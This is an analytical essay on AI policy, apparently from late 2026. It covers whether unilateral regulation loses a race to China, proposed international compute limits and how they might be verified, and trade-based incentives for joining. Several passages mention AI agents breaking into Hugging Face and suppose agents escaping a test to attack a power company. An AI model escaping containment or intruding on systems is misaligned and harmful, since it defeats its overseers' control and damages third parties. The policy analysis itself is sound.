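There is a little evidence on how rivals respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players responded to their opponent's previous behaviour and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. An outsider that was catching up might therefore become more careful, while American developers who had lost their lead might become less careful. But governments and companies may behave differently from people playing a game.

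Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both complications, that every laboratory adds to the risk and that its rivals respond to what it does. When three laboratories each put half their computing power into making models more capable, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same very low share, the risk falls to 6%. Acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule does, but even that is inconsistent with the claim that restraint by one side is useless.

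The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. The rivals' response also depends on the stakes. If one of three similar laboratories restrains itself slightly, the other two slow down if the winner's prize is more than three times what each would have anyway, and speed up if it is less. Gan also does not model foreign governments. A rule that bound only American developers would work like a common rule among them, but like one-sided restraint towards China.

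### Which rules survive the objection

Many rules slow AI development very little. A developer can publish a safety framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers while its training runs continue. Even a requirement to give the government access to a model 21 days before release, as in Senator Warner's July bill, would delay sales more than research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines whether giving up regulation to win the race is likely to bring large gains in national security. Ending reporting duties almost certainly would not, since the American lead rests mainly on chips and abolishing a quarterly summary would add nothing to it.

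Amodei's proposals divide in a similar way. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the Anthropic chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever its competitors did. Limits on the rate of progress come in later steps, which need coordination among companies and then among governments. Anthropic, a leading developer, evidently thinks it can accept outside scrutiny on its own but can slow down only if others do too.

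Rules that burden laboratories less also reduce risk less. In Gan's model, making every laboratory raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. Limiting their speed as well would lower it to about 4%. A government that adopts only reporting duties avoids the race objection, but it should not expect them to reduce risk as much as a limit on development would.

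The best defence of stricter rules is that a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that to make its systems safe, and he proposed export controls to create such a lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours a longer American lead, to allow more time for managing risks. But six months would use up most or all of the present lead, if the gap between released models is a good guide. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, though, they would slow down somewhat when the Americans did.

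No single company can use this lead to slow down, because its closest competitor is usually another American company. If Anthropic waited three months, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before Moonshot did. An American law could make them all wait together, so competition between companies is a reason to have domestic rules, even if foreign competition is a reason not to. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. The current lead is shorter than that, which is why the plan ends with an attempt at global coordination.

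Domestic rules also prevent domestic harm, regardless of what other countries do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, better containment at OpenAI would have made a difference and Chinese restraint would not. A duty to protect model weights from theft even helps to preserve the lead. This is a strong argument for reporting, security and testing duties, but a much weaker one for a halt, because a country can prevent many such accidents with less burdensome rules, and a halt would still leave it exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

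### Bargaining and shared fear

A state that already regulates its own developers may be more credible when it asks others to do the same. It has inspectors, reporting channels and some experience of which rules work, and it has already made the sacrifice it is asking of others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a decision to go faster can create the threat that was used to justify it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

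These arguments are mostly plausible rather than proven. Nobody has shown that one country's domestic AI law led a rival to restrain its own developers. That hardly matters for reporting duties, which are worth having even if no other country follows. It matters much more for a country that halts first, because it can no longer offer its own halt in exchange for a rival's, and it would have to restart its laboratories if the rival carried on.

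Rivals may also fear losing control of their own systems. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Trump argued for unfettered development. On that day, at least, Xi sounded more open to limits than Trump, whereas the objection usually assumes that China would be less willing to accept them.

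But a leader gives up nothing by making a public statement. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* notes that China had called the companies' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". China has an obvious reason to be suspicious, since some of the people proposing a slowdown also want to limit its supply of chips. Even a government that sincerely fears losing control may still race if it is certain that its rival will continue, as in the bleakest of the models. Fear restrains it only if it believes that holding back will change what the rival does or make a catastrophe less likely.

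### Halting alone

The effect of a unilateral halt depends heavily on its length. If every American developer stopped training for three months, the United States would lose about two-fifths to three-quarters of its measured lead but would probably still be ahead, and it might learn something valuable about the models it already has. During a two-year halt, China could match today's best American models with its existing chips, and nobody could be confident that it would stop there.

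A long American halt makes sense mainly if American and Chinese systems are about equally dangerous and each new one adds to the risk, because one dangerous developer is then better than two. But if the first superintelligence will determine the outcome and American developers are even moderately more careful, a halt increases the danger. Most of the people who now call for a slowdown in the industry, including Amodei, have made it conditional on others joining.

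## Could rival governments agree on limits and check that they are kept?

Joint limits would weaken the race objection considerably, since no country would have to hold back alone. Governments are far from agreeing on them. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military operations, but no international agreement limited frontier AI development.

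### What governments have accepted

The most ambitious joint statement of 2026 came from Finland and Norway. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. Nobody signed for the United States or China, which together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Britain, France, India and Japan were also missing from the original list.

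The Call asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and let independent experts evaluate their models. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call does not name a threshold or specify who would make the tests mandatory, and UN members that agreed to explore an institution would not be committed to founding one.

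The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call, as Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that such calls were welcome but that the situation required practical solutions. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies then met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something serious went wrong. On 23 November the UN held a special summit in Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister thought the summit had heeded the Call. But the Finnish transport ministry summarised the summit's main message as being that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its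 benefits more evenly.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected an international scheme. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Five days later he said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

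Trump's officials were still negotiating with China. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. After the September summit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. China confirmed the channel and announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes'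 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that this was an accident and help stop the intrusion. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served a similar purpose, and it did not limit weapons either. The dialogue might go a little further, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

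The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview Trump gave after meeting Xi in Shenzhen. He said both leaders favoured them but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as EconoTimes summarised it, records Trump calling for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism.

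Bessent was more specific the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described an understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own targets in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It seems to extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding affects how a company trains a model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

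### Three designs for an agreement

Researchers have drafted much stronger agreements than these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as auditors found the risks acceptable. The auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the auditors and have the authority to pause development.

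Haydn Belfield, also writing in 2025, proposed building on domestic law through an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would harmonise and monitor national rules on frontier AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then bar states without certified rules from importing advanced chips, which could leave them unable to train large models. Trager and colleagues suggested similar controls on exports of specialised hardware to uncertified jurisdictions.

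The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop most frontier development, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would cover even models that were only near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so training either again would be illegal, although people could keep using existing models. An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few members with power to change the rules, so that the council can react quickly.

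| Proposal | What happens above the threshold | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Training continues if audits are satisfactory | National safety institutes | Nobody has defined acceptable risk |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National law applies, under international supervision | National regulators, certified by the agency | Little hold over states that make their own chips |
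| Scher and colleagues' halt | Training stops | A council led by the United States and China | Very high cost, and no political support yet |

The choice between a conditional treaty and a general halt depends mostly on whether auditors can tell that a frontier model is safe. If they can, a halt needlessly gives up a great deal, but if they can't, the treaty will certify dangerous models. Since today's evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe, auditors would often have to guess.

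Belfield's design is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own chip industry, so neither would lose its whole supply if the agency refused to certify it. The design would work better on the Gulf states and other countries that import their chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want every country to join eventually, and would introduce the restrictions in stages. They admit that their plan would give up America's technological lead, could leak secrets to inspectors and would deprive people of useful AI. Writing in 2025, they judged the plan technically sufficient if governments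 adopted it then, but warned that further progress could weaken it. The longer governments waited, the lower the council would have to set the limits, because training keeps getting more efficient.

### How many chips a breach would take

The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each and the time they run. For H100s at half their peak speed (5 × 10^14 operations a second), a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

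10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 23,000 chip-days

A cheater could use a few chips for a long time or many for a short time. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and cooling.

| H100 chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 4 years | About 400 years | Probably nobody |
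| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 23 days | 6 years | The chip seller, perhaps the power company |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2.3 days | 8 months | The power company, and possibly satellite analysts |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 6 hours | 23 days | Anyone with good satellite images |

Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored buildings. A group of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and uses about as much power as 20 American homes. The cap looks well chosen for the prohibited level of training, since 16 chips would need four years to reach that level, or about two using less precise 8-bit arithmetic. But they could pass 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to seek approval begins, in about two weeks.

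A secret cluster of about 1,000 chips would be harder to detect, because it would fit inside an ordinary factory or office block and its power use would not look unusual there. It could break the 10^24 limit in less than a month. Breaking a limit of 10^26 would take the same cluster six years, so a cheater who wanted to finish sooner would have to build a much more conspicuous one. A higher limit is therefore far easier to check, but it allows far more capable models. A cheater might also link 63 groups of 16 chips over the internet. Each group would be small enough to escape monitoring, but training over slow connections would take longer and involve many more people.

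### Counting the chips and finding them

Verification would start with each government declaring its AI chips, who owns them and where they are. Other parties could check this list against factory output, sales records and customs data. New chips would be the easiest to track because a few companies control their production. These include TSMC, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the three companies that make most of the special memory. Factories could register every chip before shipping it.

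The existing stock of chips is harder to count. With about 17 million H100-equivalents worldwide, an error of 1% would leave 170,000 unaccounted for, more than enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days. Smugglers have already moved chips without accurate records, and outsiders know less about Chinese factories than about TSMC's. A count can therefore rule out a very large hidden programme long before it is accurate enough to rule out a cluster of 1,000 chips.

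Large data centres are much easier to find than chips are to count. They need new power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which are visible from space, and they give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Scher and colleagues propose combining power monitoring with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. They want the United States and China each to be able to check independently, since neither would rely on the other's word or entirely trust an international staff.

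Inspectors at a declared site could compare serial numbers with the register and leave seals and cameras. They could find a large discrepancy without examining every chip. If they picked 300 chips at random from 100,000 and all were in place, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were missing. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, and a cluster of that size is the hardest to find. To be equally confident that no more than 16 were missing, they would have to check about 16,000.

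Occasional visits would not be enough either. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed 10^24 FLOP in a few hours using chips it lawfully held, then return them to their normal uses before inspectors arrived. Inspectors therefore also have to know what the chips are doing.

### Establishing what the chips are computing

Chips that serve customers and chips that train a new model look the same from outside, but they communicate differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange information about how to adjust the model, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore limit large training runs by restricting the connections between small groups of chips, while letting each group work at full speed. They would not have to read any of the company's software, which makes this method attractive to companies with secrets to protect.

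Reinforcement learning makes the method less reliable. During this training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. Only the later step of adjusting the model needs the fast connections. Methods that let distant sites train a model together with little communication create a similar problem.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough check in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts and check that the fingerprints matched. If 5% of the parts were false, checking 60 of them would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one false part.

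This could show how much computation a developer had used and on what kind of data. But it covers only chips that keep accurate fingerprints, so it depends on the earlier count. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to tell harmless rounding differences from forgery. They would need to repeat the work somewhere neither government could copy the model, such as a jointly guarded building with no outside connections. Nobody has yet run such a building for rival states.

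In the long run, the chips themselves might report what they are doing. Recent Nvidia chips can already produce a signed statement about the software that controls them. This feature was designed for customers who rent computers and do not trust the owner. In an arms-control agreement, it would have to withstand tampering by a government that has the chips in its own buildings and can take them apart. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from comparable protections in Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, so today's features would not be enough. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors permanently on site while tamper-resistant chips are developed. Those chips would reduce the number of inspections and allow a wider range of safe uses.

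### People who can report a breach

A secret training programme needs engineers, technicians and managers, and some of them may object to it. An agreement could require each government to let inspectors interview staff in private and to give staff a secure way to contact an international office.

Domestic whistleblower laws would not be enough, because the government itself may be breaking the rules. Someone who reported a secret military laboratory could be prosecuted for espionage. The international office would have to hide that person's identity, and other governments would have to offer the person and their family asylum. Even then, the protection would work better in some countries than in others. A Chinese engineer would run a far greater risk than an American who talked to a journalist or a member of Congress, so the United States might reasonably doubt that the arrangement was equal.

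*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods in six layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a government that cheats has to evade all of them. If each layer had only a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the chance of escaping all six would be 0.5^6, or less than 2%. The real chance of escape would be higher, because a government that can tamper with the chips in a building can probably also choose who works there.

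Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually check compliance this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet and nobody has tested it against a determined opponent. Governments could start interviews, whistleblower programmes, chip registers and site visits fairly soon, since these mainly require laws and trained staff. The monitoring devices and tamper-resistant chips need years of engineering. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors and informants, and would work much better for a high limit on large data centres than for a low limit on small clusters.

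### Why research is harder to check

Many important training methods begin as experiments on eight H100s or fewer, which fit in a single server and use about 11 kilowatts. Satellites will not detect experiments this small, and researchers can work out a new idea on a whiteboard without any chips.

Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher and colleagues name interviews and whistleblowers as the main methods for this part of their treaty. Inspectors could also track where well-known researchers work, what they publish and who pays them. If 50 leading specialists in training methods stopped publishing and moved to the same town, an intelligence service would have reason to investigate. The American physicists who went to Los Alamos left this kind of trace. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned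 Stalin.

But an unusual career move is weak evidence, and many researchers would have innocent reasons for silence because companies already keep their best methods secret. Scher's 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions relies on deterring most researchers rather than catching every small project. Deterrence could slow progress a lot without giving either government confidence that the other had stopped.

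Automation might make some research easier to monitor. A thousand AI agents working on new training methods need many chips, so the research would move back into buildings that inspectors can watch. Under the 16-chip cap, nobody could legally run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs about 38 H100s, outside a monitored site. But smaller models need far fewer chips, and they keep improving.

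### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, shows what can happen when governments agree on a prohibition without inspections. The United States had already abandoned its programme, the decision that encouraged Bill Joy. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records.

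Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons, which included anthrax, plague and smallpox. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

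In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and nobody could visit the plant to check. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

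Without inspections, people on the Soviet side also formed false beliefs. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly running a similar programme. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991, and moved to the United States the following year. If such visits had begun in 1975, Soviet leaders might still have continued their programme, but they would have lost one of their justifications for it.

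This pattern could fairly easily recur with AI. A government could sign a limit, announce that its companies were complying, and move the forbidden work into a laboratory with a civilian name. There would be no risk of an anthrax outbreak exposing the work, although escaped AI agents might expose it.

### What inspectors have caught and missed

Agreements with inspectors have done better, but each had gaps that a cheater could use.

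| Agreement | What inspectors checked | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear material that states had declared | Iraq's secret enrichment work before 1991, some of it at a site they visited regularly |
| INF Treaty (1987), on American and Soviet land-based missiles | Bases, the destruction of missiles and the gates of two factories | A new Russian missile, which the United States said broke the treaty after inspections had ended |
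| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared stocks, their destruction and chemical factories | Weapons that Syria kept after it joined in 2013 |

The INF Treaty is the clearest success. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for 13 years American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and could check large loads as they left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments accepted this intrusion during the Cold War, so other rivals might too. Limits on AI would be harder to check because data centres, unlike missiles, have many uses. As at nuclear power stations, most of what happens there is lawful, and inspectors have to make sure that nobody diverts equipment to prohibited uses.

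Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over computer inspectors because enriched uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later. A finished computation leaves no physical residue, and its owner can delete the result or copy it to a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who arrive a month late may find only the records and the staff.

Iraq's case led the IAEA to ask states for access to undeclared places as well, under an additional protocol it approved in 1997. An AI agreement would need the same right from the beginning because an illegal cluster can be so small. However, governments may not use such a right. In the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no government demanded a challenge inspection, partly because an unsuccessful one would have been embarrassing. A fixed number of short-notice visits every year would avoid this problem, since nobody would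 have to make an accusation first.

### How an agreement would end

The purpose of an agreement determines when it should end. A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous race can end when the rivals no longer fear each other, but one meant to prevent unsafe superintelligence has to last until somebody knows how to build a safe one. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Governments would still have to decide which scientists to ask and how many could disagree.

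The governments would also have to decide who could lift the limits. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could keep the limits in place indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind and liked things as they were. If either could lift them alone, they would last only as long as the less patient government wanted. A fixed term of five years would avoid both problems, but each side would prepare for the last day by buying chips and hiring researchers. It might be better to raise the limit in steps, for example tenfold at a time, with each step taken only after both governments had accepted the evidence from the previous one. Inspectors could stay throughout.

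Arms treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other countries had nearly four years to respond, though they failed to prevent the test.

An AI agreement would leave the other members much less time to respond to a withdrawal. In three months, 100,000 H100s could perform nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 400 times the Scher draft's limit. A notice period would help only if the chips stayed sealed until it ended, and even then the departing state could start a large training run the next day. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by removing centrifuges and most of the enriched uranium, which lengthened the time Iran would need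 to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Negotiators could likewise limit the number of chips at each site and keep the equipment that connects them in another country. A state that left would then have to rebuild its clusters before it could use them, and the other members would see it doing so.

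## What could persuade outsiders to join?

A state that stays outside a limit on frontier AI gets much of the benefit without restricting its own developers. If other countries stop their developers from building a dangerous system, the outside state's people are safer too, and its companies can sell what the others have given up. Economists call this free riding, and it is a large part of why agreements to protect something everyone shares often end up with few members or weak promises.

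Members can make joining more attractive by opening their markets only to other members, sharing technology that outsiders cannot get, or paying part of the cost of complying. Subsidies mainly help governments that are willing to join but poor.

### Free riders and the climate club

The economist William Nordhaus studied the use of market access in a 2015 paper on climate clubs, whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He found that without the tariff, no stable coalition cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. A tariff of a few per cent could bring in nearly every region of the world at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, so joining a club cannot cost countries much more than the penalty for staying out.

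An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the club matters. Suppose there are 20 states, and each one that holds back loses 10 units of benefit but makes every state, including itself, safer by an amount worth 2 units. If all 20 hold back, each gains 20 × 2 − 10 = 30 units. But any one of them would do better by dropping out, since it would avoid losing 10 units and give up only 2, so none holds back.

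Now suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 1. The outsider gains by joining if

number of members × 1 > 10 − 2

A club of ten will grow until it includes everyone, while a club of eight will fall apart.

The result changes if one of the 20 states is a superpower that would lose 60 by giving up its lead. It would lose only 19 from restrictions by all the others, so it stays out. If it also imposes a penalty of 10 on each state that joins, a small state is better off joining only if the club already has more than 18 members. There are only 18 other small states, so the club never forms.

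### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues designed the most detailed scheme of this kind for AI. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards. For example, they might require licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
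3. An International AI Organization checks whether the state has the right laws and can enforce them, and then certifies it or refuses.
4. Certified states ban imports of products if any AI in their supply chain comes from an uncertified state.
5. Certified states may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.
6. After a transition period, a state must have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

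Certifying states rather than firms helps protect commercial secrets, because only a company's own government examines its training methods. The last step deals with free riding among the enforcers. Punishing an outsider usually hurts the punisher too, so each member hopes the others will do it. A member that did not enforce the bans would therefore lose its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another, much as the club of ten unravels once it shrinks to eight.

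The import ban would be hard to apply to physical goods. An uncertified model may have helped design the brakes of a car that contains no AI, and a customs officer would have no way to tell. A ban on AI services would be much easier to enforce, at least against companies that bill their customers.

Trager and colleagues think the bans would be compatible with international trade law, which lets states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The legal argument is less certain when a ban depends on how a product was made rather than on the product itself. However, in 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges upheld an American ban of this kind, on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, after the United States had made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate. Nordhaus's uniform tariff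 would be simpler to collect, but he accepted that it would require changes to trade law.

### If a large state refuses

If the EU, Japan, Canada and 30 other countries started the scheme and the United States refused certification, the fourth step would require members to stop buying American AI, which includes most of the best models and much of the software built on them. They have already experienced this on a small scale. The American export control order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone. Two weeks later, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) described a similar restriction at another leading developer. The EU waited about three months for Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful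 model, months later* (2026). If members banned American AI, they would lose access in the same way, but for longer.

The club would have some leverage through exports if it included the Netherlands and Taiwan, but only over the supply of new chips, and the United States could retaliate. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against governments that impose new requirements on American technology firms. *Europe's regulatory double bind*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that the commerce secretary has linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, and suggests that such pressure, along with resistance inside Europe, contributed to a delay in those rules. Canada has been firmer, at least in public. After American officials and companies urged the G20 not to regulate, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon,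 said the country would stick with its own AI rules (Hemmadi, 2026).

The problem would be different if the United States joined and China refused. China already has only limited access to advanced American chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure, and offering to supply them would be more persuasive. A ban on Chinese AI services would somewhat reduce Chinese developers' foreign sales, but those developers earn little compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the ban could not stop people from downloading open-weight models. Only a ban on ordinary Chinese goods would do China serious harm, but it would also harm the buyers of those goods.

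Certification therefore looks most useful for persuading states that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. Most countries are in that position, including possible hosts for a developer that wanted to leave a member state, but the two countries with the most advanced AI are not.

### The Brussels effect

A jurisdiction with a large market can also spread its rules without asking others to join. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU law there, and often finds it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business. It may then ask its own government to adopt those rules so that domestic competitors face the same costs. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Trager and colleagues report that it influenced companies or governments in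 at least 120 countries.

Evidence of a similar effect from the AI Act is thin. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those frameworks referred to the Act, and 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That works out to about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of the sample. Some of them sell in Europe and have to comply anyway, which is ordinary law enforcement and not a Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one developer, the French company Mistral, cited the Act in its privacy documents. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, since a developer would be more likely to discuss the Act in a safety framework.

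The Brussels effect depends on companies being unable to separate their European business from the rest, and AI companies often can. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American firms responded to earlier digital laws by changing only their European services. A developer can likewise switch off a feature or add a warning for users in one region. Some safety work is harder to divide by region. If European law requires a developer to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the result applies in every market, and better protection of the model's weights protects everyone. The effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, and weakest for restrictions on who may use a model and how.

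A company can also keep a model out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but this offers limited reassurance because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Still, none of the models released to the public in the first five months of 2026 came late to Europe, so these developers evidently thought the market was worth the trouble.

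The threat of exclusion matters least for models that a company never meant to sell. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role". Even if the Act covers such models, the EU would have to pressure OpenAI through its other products. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has begun to use its powers this way by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards.

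### Ozone, aviation and money laundering

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful use of trade limits to attract members. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members stopped importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. The treaty could not take effect until states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its members made up most of the market from the start.

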